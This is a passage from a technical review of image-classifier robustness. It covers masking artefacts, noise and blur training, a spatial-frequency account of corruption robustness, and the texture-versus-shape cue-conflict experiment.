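Suppose the score is 8 for the original picture and 5 for the one without the cue. If a swap in an early layer lowers the original picture's score to 5.6, W is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. If a swap in a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, W is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, and almost all of the cue's effect remains.

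Wang and Lu looked for the point where W fell to 0.2 or lower and stayed there for three layers in a row. On two collections of composite pictures, one of birds and one of cars, they found this point in 86 to 93 per cent of cases, typically 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network. By then, the cue had influenced responses at other locations, and replacing the responses at its own location no longer undid the effect. Replacing responses over a wider area delayed this point but did not eliminate it.

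The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, refers to these internal swaps, not to pixels that the classifier never received. For the edits in this report, the finding supports dropping tokens before the first self-attention layer, because after that layer the other tokens already contain information from them. The influence of a black square presumably spreads in the same way, so ignoring its location only in a late layer would not stop it from affecting the other tokens.

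Wang and Lu give two accuracies for their correction method on the hardest group of bird pictures, 93.8 per cent in one place and 85.4 per cent in another, so the exact figures need some caution.

### Retraining with half the squares missing

If black squares mislead ResNet-50 because they are unfamiliar, training on them should help. Jain and colleagues trained new versions of both networks on pictures with a random half of the squares missing. They again blacked out the missing squares for ResNet-50 and dropped their tokens for ViT-S.

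The new ResNet-50 kept its original predictions much longer as squares disappeared. ViT-S changed little, even though its first version had always received all 196 tokens during training. The visible squares therefore often held enough information for a stable prediction, but the ordinary ResNet-50 failed to use it.

Hooker and colleagues (2018) had already proposed retraining, in a method called RemOve And Retrain, to test which parts of a picture matter. Jain and colleagues point out that the test then describes the retrained network instead of the original one. Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. A single ResNet-50 took them about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

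### Covered birds that a network still recognises

Fill and blur can also remove too little. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* reports a test on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's bird classes. The researchers used a separate network to find the outline of each bird, then replaced everything inside the outline in four ways. One of these, inpainting, uses a generative network to fill the gap with plausible background. They then used Inception-v3, a convolutional network, to classify the species.

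| What replaced the bird | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3 |
| Blurred bird | 26.4 |
| Grey | 13.3 |
| Inpainted background | 8.9 |
| Random noise | 4.4 |

Guessing among the 52 bird classes would be correct about 2 per cent of the time. A grey fill removes the plumage but leaves a bird-shaped silhouette, and blur also keeps the broad colours. A network can give the same answer after an edit because some of the evidence remains.

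The inpainted pictures have no silhouette, yet Inception-v3 still classified 8.9 per cent of them correctly. The surroundings may have indicated the species, or the outline may have missed parts of some birds. Accuracy was lowest with noise, although noise leaves the bird's shape visible. The noise may have disrupted the network's use of the surroundings as well as hiding the bird.

This makes accuracy an ambiguous measure of how well an edit removes something. The researchers conclude that inpainting removes the bird's features more effectively than blur or grey does. By the same measure, noise would remove them even more effectively, but its low accuracy could come partly from artefacts.

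Inpainting can also produce unrealistic fills. When the researchers reversed the task and used the generative network to fill in everything around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background. They attribute this to the network's training, which had not prepared it to generate a scene from the main object alone.

Blurring a whole photograph can still leave a lot of evidence. The same study blurred 2,000 photographs in their entirety with σ = 10, and the average confidence was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 by chance. In the deletion game, a classifier could therefore keep much of its confidence even when the mask covers the whole picture.

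Jain and colleagues found less missingness bias with blur than with constant fill, but they could still roughly identify some fully blurred pictures by eye. Their blur had σ = 10, but its window was only 21 pixels wide, which cut off so much of the curve that it spread light only about as far as a full Gaussian with σ = 5.5. Blur may have changed fewer answers because it creates fewer artefacts, because it removes less of the picture, or both.

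### Dividing a loss of accuracy into two parts

*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* tries to calculate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from lost information. The researchers use a method that ranks the pixels of each picture by importance. They blur a growing share of the pixels, starting with the most important, and plot the network's accuracy. They then repeat this, starting with the least important.

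Let F be the area above the first accuracy curve and U the area above the second. A larger area means a greater loss. Each is the sum of an information part (I) and an artefact part (A):

F = F(I) + F(A)

U = U(I) + U(A)

Only F and U are measurable. To learn about the artefacts, the researchers repeat both tests with masks borrowed from other, randomly chosen pictures and shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. A borrowed mask should hide useful and useless pixels about equally in both tests. Any difference between the new areas, F(b) and U(b), should therefore come from artefacts:

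F(b) − U(b) ≈ F(A) − U(A)

U(A) can't be larger than U if lost information never improves accuracy. This gives an upper limit, d, for the artefact part of F:

F(A) ≤ d = U + F(b) − U(b)

The information part then lies between F − d and F.

In an invented example, a network classifies every clean picture correctly, and we then blur up to 20 per cent of the pixels. If accuracy averages 50 per cent when the most important pixels are blurred first, F is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If it averages 90 per cent when the least important are blurred first, U is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. With borrowed masks, averages of 75 and 80 per cent give areas of 0.05 and 0.04. The limit on artefacts is 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.03, so lost information accounts for between 0.07 and 0.10, which is 70 to 100 per cent of F.

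The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The two kinds of harm simply add up. In practice an artefact may do more damage when little evidence is left.
- A borrowed mask causes the same artefacts, on average, as a picture's own mask. This would be doubtful for masks from a free search, which can fit their edges to one picture.
- Removing information never helps. Fong and colleagues' porcupine is a possible exception, since blurring most of that photograph raised its score.

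The researchers applied a slightly more cautious version to ResNet-50, using a blur of σ = 14, which reduced accuracy to zero when it covered the whole picture. The range of uncertainty was small enough for them to rank four methods of finding important pixels, all of which did better than a random ranking. So at least for this blur, artefacts do not explain the whole loss. The result is weaker evidence about constant fill, which produced more missingness bias than blur in Jain and colleagues' tests.

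### Explanations that depend on the fill colour

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a widely used method of finding the regions behind a classifier's answer. It divides a picture into regions, covers random combinations of them and records the score of the original class each time. It then fits a simple formula:

score ≈ w(0) + w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + …

Here x(i) is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is covered. The regions with the largest weights, w(i), form the explanation. The method assumes that covering a region only removes its contents, so a fill that acts as evidence distorts the weights.

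The study of inpainting tested a classifier on a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered its confidence from 0.832 to 0.391. When LIME left the car visible and greyed out parts of the background, the confidence fell to 0.003. Taken literally, the second result would mean that the background matters more than the car.

Jain and colleagues tested how much LIME's explanations depend on the fill colour. They ran it with eight colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. Each explanation used 1,000 random combinations of covered regions. For every pair of colours, they compared the lists of most important regions using Jaccard similarity, the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share ten regions score 10 / 30 = 0.33. Two random lists of 20 from 196 regions would score about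 0.05.

On average over 10,000 photographs, ResNet-50 explanations made with different fill colours agreed little more than random lists did. The fill colour, which has nothing to do with the photograph, largely determined which regions looked important. ViT-S explanations made by dropping tokens use no fill colour, so they necessarily agree, but this agreement does not prove them correct.

The researchers therefore also removed the regions that each explanation ranked highest and counted how often the network's answer changed. Removing the top regions from a good explanation should change answers sooner than removing those from a poor one. The researchers compared a network's own explanation with explanations from a second copy of the same design and from the other design, and with a random list of regions.

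For ResNet-50, all four explanations changed the answers at about the same rate. For ViT-S, its own explanation worked best, followed by the one from its second copy, while the other two had little effect. After ResNet-50 was retrained on images with missing squares, its own explanation also worked best.

Black squares changed the ordinary ResNet-50's answers wherever they fell, so the test could not be used to distinguish a good list from a bad one. The result therefore does not prove that the model's explanations were worthless. Masks from the deletion game, made with black fill on a 14 × 14 grid, also did no better than random lists. Fong and Vedaldi's masks had compared well with other methods in their own tests, but those tests blurred single boxes, which creates far fewer hard edges than scattered black squares.

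## Training on distorted images and the role of spatial frequency

Training ResNet-50 on pictures with missing squares made its answers much more stable when squares were removed. Training on blurred and noisy pictures also helps with blur and noise, as expected if they do harm because they are unfamiliar. But engineers can't list every distortion a camera will produce, so the gain also has to carry over to distortions that were not in the training set. In an early test it hardly did, even between two similar kinds of noise. Later tests showed large gains on some new distortions and losses on others. Spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across a picture, explains part of this pattern.

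### People and networks on the same pictures

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared classifiers with people in a laboratory. Most people say "dog" instead of naming one of ImageNet's 120 breeds, so the researchers grouped some of its classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. For networks already trained on ImageNet, they added up the confidences of the classes in each category and took the category with the highest total as the answer.

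People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The short display and the noise pattern were meant to limit feedback within the brain, because the networks process a picture in a single forward pass. Each experiment had between three and six observers, and the twelve experiments produced 82,880 answers.

Each experiment used one distortion. Two experiments changed only the colours, and the others used distortions such as blur, noise, lower contrast, rotation and high-pass filtering, which subtracts a blurred copy of the picture and leaves the fine detail. GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did slightly better than the networks when contrast was lowered, and much better under blur, noise, high-pass filtering and rotation.

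The test pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably trained on undistorted versions of them. This should have helped the networks, which makes their poor results more striking. The groups of observers were small and one observer was also an author, but the large differences between observers and networks are good evidence that much of the networks' error is avoidable.

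People's answers stayed fairly evenly spread over the 16 categories as the images became more distorted, while the networks increasingly favoured a few categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost everything "bottle". Black squares had a similar effect on ResNet-50.

### Better than people on one noise, near chance on another

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks, nearly identical to ResNet-50, on the 16 categories. Each network in the first group learned from pictures with one type of distortion at varying strengths. One type was salt-and-pepper noise, the black and white specks used in the Cloud Vision test. Another was uniform noise, which adds a random number between −w and w to each pixel, with every value equally likely.

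Before adding either noise, the researchers removed the colour and reduced the contrast to 30 per cent. The table gives accuracy at a medium strength of each distortion: blur with σ = 7 pixels, uniform noise with w = 0.35 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and salt-and-pepper noise on 20 per cent of pixels. Random guessing would be correct 6.25 per cent of the time.

| Who or what classified the pictures | Colour (%) | Blur (%) | Uniform noise (%) | Salt-and-pepper noise (%) |
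|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5 | 49.8 | 45.6 | Not tested |
| Network trained on colour pictures | 96.7 | 21.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Network trained on blur | 86.1 | 92.6 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Network trained on uniform noise | 8.1 | 20.6 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Network trained on salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |

Training on a distortion therefore took a network from far below human accuracy to far above it. This suggests that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them and that the network's design could extract it. But the network trained on uniform noise was no better than chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and one trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored only 10.2 per cent on uniform noise, although Geirhos and colleagues say that the two noises look similar to people.

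The networks trained on noise also failed on ordinary colour pictures. Their training included no photographs in colour or at full contrast, so narrow training could explain part of the problem. However, two other networks trained on colour pictures and every distortion in this part of the study except one, and each still did poorly on the distortion it missed. The network trained without uniform noise scored 95.5 per cent on colour pictures and 78.6 per cent on salt-and-pepper noise, but only 11.0 per cent on uniform noise. The one trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored 95.9 per cent on colour pictures and 71.5 per cent on uniform noise, but 13.6 per cent on salt-and-pepper noise.

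### Tuned Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C

Rusak, Schott and colleagues got a very different result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They continued training a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half the pictures in each batch and leaving the rest clean. They tuned the strength of the noise, and the best standard deviation was about 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, or 128 grey levels.

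Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2 to 49.4 per cent, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only slightly, from 76.1 to 75.9 per cent. Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's corruptions, so a fairer test is the average over the 12 corruptions that aren't noise, which rose from 42.3 to 47.1 per cent. Accuracy improved by 11 percentage points on glass blur, 10 on pixelation, 9 on JPEG compression and 8 on defocus blur.

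Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise from 24 to 57 per cent, so training on one type of noise can help a great deal with another. Of the results, this one conflicts most directly with the earlier study.

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used much stronger noise. This isn't obvious from the settings. Uniform noise with w = 0.35 has a standard deviation of w / √3, or about 0.20, which is less than 0.5. But the 2018 study had already reduced the contrast of the pictures to 30 per cent, so relative to the picture the noise was as strong as

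0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67

on a photograph at full contrast. Salt-and-pepper noise on 20 per cent of pixels comes to about 0.75 by the same calculation. Both are well above ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise, 0.38. With so little of the picture left, a network may need to have learned the exact statistics of the noise to separate the two.

Noise strength is probably not the whole explanation, however. The 2018 training pictures had eight levels of uniform noise, from w = 0 to w = 0.9. On the same scale, five of the eight were equivalent to 0.39 or less, weaker than the best setting in 2020. Rusak and colleagues also started with a network that could already classify clean photographs, and they kept including clean photographs in its training. The results were worse when they trained a network on noise from the beginning. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how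 much each contributed.

The strength of the training noise also affects how well the gains carry over to other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with the five noise strengths that ImageNet-C uses. It did better on the three noises, with accuracies of 64 to 67 per cent instead of 57 to 59, but worse on the other 12 corruptions, where it averaged 45.2 per cent.

They then trained a second network to generate the random pixel noise that most often misled the classifier, while training the classifier on the noisy images. This raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C to 51.1 per cent, or 47.7 per cent when the benchmark's three types of noise are excluded. The generator changed each pixel independently. A version that could produce patterns 3 pixels wide achieved 39 per cent accuracy on snow, compared with 36 per cent for the original.

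The researchers measured how much noise each classifier could tolerate by adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to every test picture until the classifier got it wrong. For the median picture, the ordinary ResNet-50 failed at a standard deviation of about 26 grey levels. The classifier trained on Gaussian noise failed at about 49, and the one trained against the generator at about 90.

None of this explains why training on Gaussian noise helps with blur and pixelation but not with fog, where the classifier lost 2 points.

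### Blur, noise and fill as changes in frequency

A picture can be written as a sum of smooth striped patterns, or waves, with different spacings, directions, positions and strengths. The frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats per pixel. A wave that repeats every 20 pixels has a frequency of 0.05, and one that repeats every 4 pixels has a frequency of 0.25. A calculation called the Fourier transform finds the strength, or amplitude, of each wave.

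Gaussian blur multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels preserves about 82% of an image's amplitude at a spatial frequency of 0.05 cycles per pixel, but only about 0.7% at 0.25 cycles per pixel. If σ doubles, the same loss occurs at half the frequency.

Noise adds waves to a photograph without changing the ones already there. Gaussian noise that is independent at each pixel has the same average power (amplitude squared) at every frequency. In a typical photograph, amplitude falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is frequency, so power falls roughly as 1/f². From a frequency of 0.05 to 0.25, the photograph's power therefore drops by a factor of about 25, while the noise's average power stays the same.

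Suppose the photograph has 25 times as much power as the noise at a spatial frequency of 0.05. The two are then equal at 0.25, and the noise is stronger at all higher frequencies. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples its power, so the two are equal at 0.125 instead. As noise gets stronger, it therefore hides fine detail first and then broader shapes. Blur removes detail in the same order. Both make the network rely more on low frequencies, which could explain why training on noise also helps with blur.

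Constant fill is harder to describe this way, because its sharp edges contain many frequencies. A bar of uniform brightness, w pixels wide, has an amplitude at frequency f proportional to

|sin(πfw)| / (πf)

The sine makes the amplitude rise and fall with frequency, but the peaks decrease only as 1/f. At a frequency of 0.25 they are about a fifth as high as at 0.05, so a plain bar affects both coarse and fine detail. Softening the bar's edges with a blur of σ = 2 makes the peaks at 0.25 less than a five-hundredth as high as those at 0.05. This also helps explain why Fong and Vedaldi's soft-edged masks produced fewer artefacts.

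Photographs also contain sharp edges, and their amplitudes fall at roughly the same rate as the bar's as frequency rises, so the mixture of frequencies alone doesn't make a filled square look unusual. The square looks unusual because of its straight borders, which depend on how the waves line up. The frequency account explains less about constant fill than about blur or noise.

### Mapping a network's sensitive frequencies

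Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested frequencies one by one. They add a single wave to a picture X:

new picture = X + r × v × U(i, j)

U(i, j) is a wave with a particular frequency and direction and a total size of 1. The number v sets its strength, and r is randomly 1 or −1. The researchers add the wave to the red, green and blue values independently, then run the classifier. They repeat this for many pictures and record the share of errors. Each wave's error rate becomes one point on a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and higher ones further out.

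For ImageNet, they tested every wave in the central 63 × 63 points of the map on all 50,000 validation photographs. The waves changed pixels by no more than about 18 grey levels on average (root mean square), yet some lowered accuracy to below 30 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. When trained with Gaussian noise, it made fewer errors at high frequencies and more at the lowest ones.

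The maps describe particular networks, not classifiers in general. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures sensitivity differently, by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient. The gradient describes how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's loss (the penalty that training minimises). Which frequencies a network was sensitive to depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Adding a term to the training objective could also shift these frequencies, which improved accuracy on robustness tests.

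### Gains on noise and losses on fog

If noise training makes a network rely on low frequencies, it should improve performance on distortions that mainly affect high frequencies and reduce it on those that mainly affect low ones. Yin and colleagues classified each corruption by subtracting the original picture from the corrupted one and examining the frequencies in the difference. For noise and many blurs, a relatively large share of the difference was at high frequencies, while for fog and lower contrast the difference was concentrated at low ones.

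The next table compares Yin and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C with those of Rusak and colleagues. Both studies used ResNet-50, but Yin and colleagues left out the JPEG compression that ImageNet-C's saved files include, so only the changes within each study are comparable.

| Pictures | Yin and colleagues, ordinary (%) | Yin and colleagues, noise-trained (%) | Rusak and colleagues, ordinary (%) | Rusak and colleagues, noise-trained (%) |
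|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76 | 74 | 76 | 76 |
| Gaussian noise | 45 | 70 | 29 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 42 | 68 | 24 | 57 |
| Glass blur | 42 | 52 | 27 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 50 | 53 | 39 | 47 |
| Zoom blur | 37 | 37 | 36 | 42 |
| Contrast | 44 | 36 | 39 | 39 |
| Fog | 57 | 47 | 46 | 44 |

In the 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, noise training lowered accuracy by 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast. The losses were much smaller in the 2020 study by Rusak and colleagues. Yin's group added noise to every training picture, with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.4, whereas Rusak's group kept half the pictures clean. The clean pictures may have helped the classifier keep using faint or fine detail, although the two training procedures also differed in other ways.

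In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues changed the frequencies directly instead of training with noise. They trained one ResNet-50 with a low-pass filter that removed the high frequencies from every picture before the network received it. Accuracy rose from 42 to 60 per cent on glass blur and from 50 to 58 per cent on defocus blur, but fell from 57 to 40 per cent on fog and from 44 to 35 per cent on contrast. A mild high-pass filter had the opposite effect, raising accuracy to 65 per cent on fog and 49 per cent on contrast, but lowering it to 44 per cent on defocus blur and from 45 to 40 per cent on Gaussian noise. These results are stronger evidence for the frequency account than the noise training alone, because the filters control which frequencies the network can use.

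The label "low frequency" can be misleading for reduced contrast. Reducing contrast weakens every spatial frequency by the same proportion, so the difference between the original photograph and the low-contrast version looks concentrated at low frequencies only because the photograph's content is. A network that has learned to ignore faint detail as probable noise may also ignore real detail that lower contrast has made faint. That would explain the loss of accuracy without any special role for low frequencies.

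Training on adversarial (worst-case) perturbations also shifts networks towards low frequencies, with more extreme results. Rusak and colleagues compared an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with an ordinary one on ImageNet-C. The adversarially trained network was much less accurate on fog (4.6 per cent, compared with 49.1) and contrast (9.3 per cent, compared with 42.8). It was no better on Gaussian noise, with an accuracy of 35.2 per cent compared with 35.7.

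### Where the frequency account fails

If this account is right, training on low-frequency noise should make a network more robust to fog. Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel pictures in ten classes. They measured the average strength of the fog corruption at each frequency, then created random noise with the same strengths. The heat map showed that training with this "fog noise" made the network more robust at low frequencies. But its accuracy on foggy images fell from 96.1 to 90.9 per cent at severity 1 and from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent at severity 5.

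A distortion's frequencies therefore don't fully determine its effect. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can more easily learn to ignore high frequencies than low ones, because photographs contain much of their information at low frequencies. Fog noise also matches fog only in the average strength of each wave, not in how the waves combine into a cloudy layer with less contrast underneath, so the training pictures may not have looked enough like fog.

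Training on altered copies of images is called data augmentation, and more varied augmentation worked better. AutoAugment uses a mixture of alterations that an algorithm optimised for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from this mixture because ImageNet-C tests those. The remaining alterations still raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 57 to 65 per cent on fog, from 44 to 57 per cent on contrast and from 45 to 58 per cent on Gaussian noise. AutoAugment helped less against noise than noise training did, but it avoided noise training's large losses on other distortions. Accuracy on zoom blur did fall, from 37 to 34 per cent.

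### Pictures that people can barely see

The damage that noise does through high frequencies suggests that they are useful for classification. Yin and colleagues measured how much information they carry by training and testing ImageNet networks on strongly filtered pictures. With a severe high-pass filter, networks still reached more than 50 per cent accuracy on 1,000 classes, although people could barely see anything in the pictures. The researchers had to divide each picture by its standard deviation to make the remaining detail visible in print. With a severe low-pass filter, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30 per cent.

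These networks were trained on filtered pictures, so their accuracy doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on high frequencies. The heat maps provide part of that evidence, because they show that ordinary networks respond strongly to changes at these frequencies. But a network could respond to added high frequencies simply because it wasn't trained to ignore them, even if it doesn't use them as evidence for the right class.

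The experiment is also a reason not to judge a picture's usefulness by eye. When an edited picture looks empty to people, a network that classifies it correctly may not be guessing.

### When the training edits resemble the test

AutoAugment's success raises another problem, because an edit that ImageNet-C's rules allow can look nearly the same as a test corruption. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give the example of shifting a picture sideways several times and overlaying the copies, which produces something like motion blur. On CIFAR-10, training on overlaid geometric changes such as shifts greatly reduced errors on motion blur, even though the training included no blur. Overlaid colour changes didn't help.

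To measure such similarity, the researchers used the last hidden layer of a network trained without the edits. For each edit t, they calculated the average change it causes in that layer:

F(t) = average over pictures x of [response to t(x) − response to x]

They then sampled 100,000 edits from a training method and found the one closest to the test corruption:

distance = smallest value of ‖F(training edit) − F(corruption)‖

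They used the closest edit rather than the average because a network may need only a few relevant examples. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. An average distance would have risen steadily as the share of impulse noise fell, predicting more errors much earlier.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic edits. For 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, error had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the corruption's distance from the training edits, so networks tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that resembled those edits. Brightness was an exception, as was fog for AutoAugment.

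The researchers then built a second test for ImageNet. They chose the ten of 30 new corruptions that differed most from ImageNet-C by a related measure, and set their strengths so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before seeing how the training methods performed. The last two columns show how many percentage points each method gains over standard training.

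| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on new corruptions (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Rusak and colleagues' noise generator | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

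Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, loses most of its gain on the new corruptions. AugMix, which overlays several differently altered copies of a picture, keeps more than half of its gain. The last two rows are less exact because other researchers trained those networks with different settings. Still, every method helps less on unfamiliar corruptions, and a narrow method such as Patch Gaussian loses more than a varied one such as AugMix. Five networks that didn't rely mainly on data augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new test isn't simply harder.

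The new corruption closest to constant fill covers parts of the picture in a checkerboard pattern. AutoAugment reduced the error on it from 49.4 to 43.8 per cent. Mintun and colleagues suggest this is because AutoAugment's rotations and shifts leave empty areas in the training pictures. The noise generator increased the error to 56.9 per cent, which fits Laugros and colleagues' results for the one-colour square.

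These results help explain why networks failed to generalize between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise in 2018. People found the two similar, but generalization depends on how similar the network's own responses to them are. Mintun and colleagues' measure uses those responses, but it is imperfect. It placed one of their new noises far from impulse noise, even though the two are similar in design and methods that helped with one usually helped with the other.

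### Noisy and blurred training data in current work

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as still a dominant way to make classifiers robust to corruptions, but instead tries to improve parts of an existing network. It measured how many robust features remained at successive depths under Gaussian noise and fog, and found fewer in the deeper layers. Dodge and Karam had seen something similar when they blurred an image of a Persian cat.

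Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, asked how much of the training data needs to be noisy. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The share of edited pictures ranged from 0% to 100%, and the edits were Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian blur, each at three strengths. They trained ten networks for each setting to average out chance differences.

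Editing 5 to 10 per cent of the training pictures sharply reduced the loss on edited test pictures, and editing more brought little further reduction. On clean pictures, the loss generally rose with the share of edited training pictures, especially for the strongest edits. These results fit Mintun and colleagues' finding that rare examples can be enough, and they suggest that the drop in accuracy on clean pictures is often avoidable.

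Each test in the study used the same type of edit as the training, so the results don't show whether the benefit carries over from one type of noise to another. The pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, which makes the results weaker evidence about large photographs. Relative to picture width, the strongest blur, σ = 2, is equivalent to σ = 14 on a 224-pixel photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich's warning about small pictures applies here too.

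Another approach starts training with blurred pictures and gradually makes them sharper, much as a baby's eyesight improves in the first months of life, so that the network learns broad shapes before fine detail. The frequency account makes this plausible, but the 2018 results call for caution. The network trained on blur reached 92.6 per cent on blurred pictures but only 7.3 per cent on uniform noise. However, its training presented different levels of blur in random order, so these results don't test a gradual schedule.

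Blurred images contain almost no high frequencies, so training on them does little to make a network use high frequencies, but it doesn't teach the network to ignore them either. Training on noisy images does teach a network to ignore them, because responding to the noise leads to mistakes. A training schedule that starts with blurred images may therefore help more with blur than with noise, and the network could start relying on fine detail again in the final stage, when it trains on sharp images.

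## The cue-conflict experiment on texture and shape

The frequency experiments show that ordinary classifiers respond strongly to fine detail, but fine detail includes both surface patterns, such as fur, and the sharp outlines of small parts, such as ears. Dodge and Karam guessed that blur harms classification by removing texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture by giving them pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

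In the cue-conflict experiment, texture means a region with the same statistics throughout, so a photograph of many bottles side by side counts as a bottle texture. Shape means all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its silhouette.

### A cat with elephant skin

The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, covering the same 16 everyday categories as the 2018 comparison of people and networks. They used only photographs that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly, so that each cue was recognisable on its own.

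An algorithm called style transfer then combined the pictures in pairs. It runs both photographs through a trained convolutional network. From the object photograph it takes the filter responses at each position in a late layer, which preserve the layout. From the texture photograph it takes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of filters responds together:

G(i, j) = sum over positions of [response of filter i × response of filter j]

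G sums over positions, so it keeps which patterns occur together but not where. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new picture in small steps until its layout resembles the object's and its Gram matrices resemble the texture's. Given a cat and a patch of elephant skin, it produces a cat shape covered in grey wrinkles.

ResNet-50 classified the original cat picture as "tabby cat" with 71.1 per cent confidence. On the combined picture, its top prediction was "Indian elephant" at 63.9 per cent, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, at 26.4 per cent.

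The image set has five images for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, for a total of 1,280. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, so the analysis of bias uses the other 1,200.

The researchers used WordNet to map the networks' 1,000 classes to the 16 categories. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) also adds up the confidences within each category, which can change the answer. If a network gives 0.30 to "tabby cat", 0.15 to "Persian cat" and 0.35 to "Indian elephant", its top class is "Indian elephant", but its top category is "cat", with 0.45.

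Ten people classified the same pictures from brief views, under conditions like those of the 2018 comparison with networks. They were told to click on the object they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The table includes only answers that matched one of the two cues.

| Who or what answered | Followed shape (%) | Followed texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
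| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The pictures may exaggerate the gap between people and networks, which is very large. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to name the texture and ignore the shape, the group still mostly named the shape. Hermann and colleagues calculate from the same data that this group named the texture correctly only 14.2 per cent of the time, against 6.25 per cent by chance. They add that style transfer uses the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so the textures may be easier for similar networks to recognise than for people. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues pasted texture photographs into object silhouettes without style transfer. People again favoured shape, while the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

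### Calculating shape bias from counts

Let S be the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture. Then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) give counts for small ResNets on 100 of the cue-conflict pictures. A network trained on ordinary photographs chose the shape 11 times and the texture 39 times, so its shape bias is 11 / (11 + 39) = 0.22. The calculation excludes the other 50 answers, which matched neither cue.

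Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so it can rise without any more answers that follow shape. If 20 of the 39 texture answers changed to something unrelated, the shape bias would be 11 / (11 + 19), or 37 per cent. Hermann and colleagues found something close to this in a ResNet-50 that had learned its features by predicting how far a picture had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for a network trained on class labels. It chose the shape only slightly more often than that network (14.2 per cent of the time against 13.5), but it chose the texture much less often (29.8 per cent against 48.2).

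Shape bias therefore measures which of two cues a network prefers, not how well it recognises shapes. Critics in 2025 and 2026 also questioned whether this preference shows what a network relies on in ordinary photographs.

### Stylized-ImageNet and the gain on ImageNet-C

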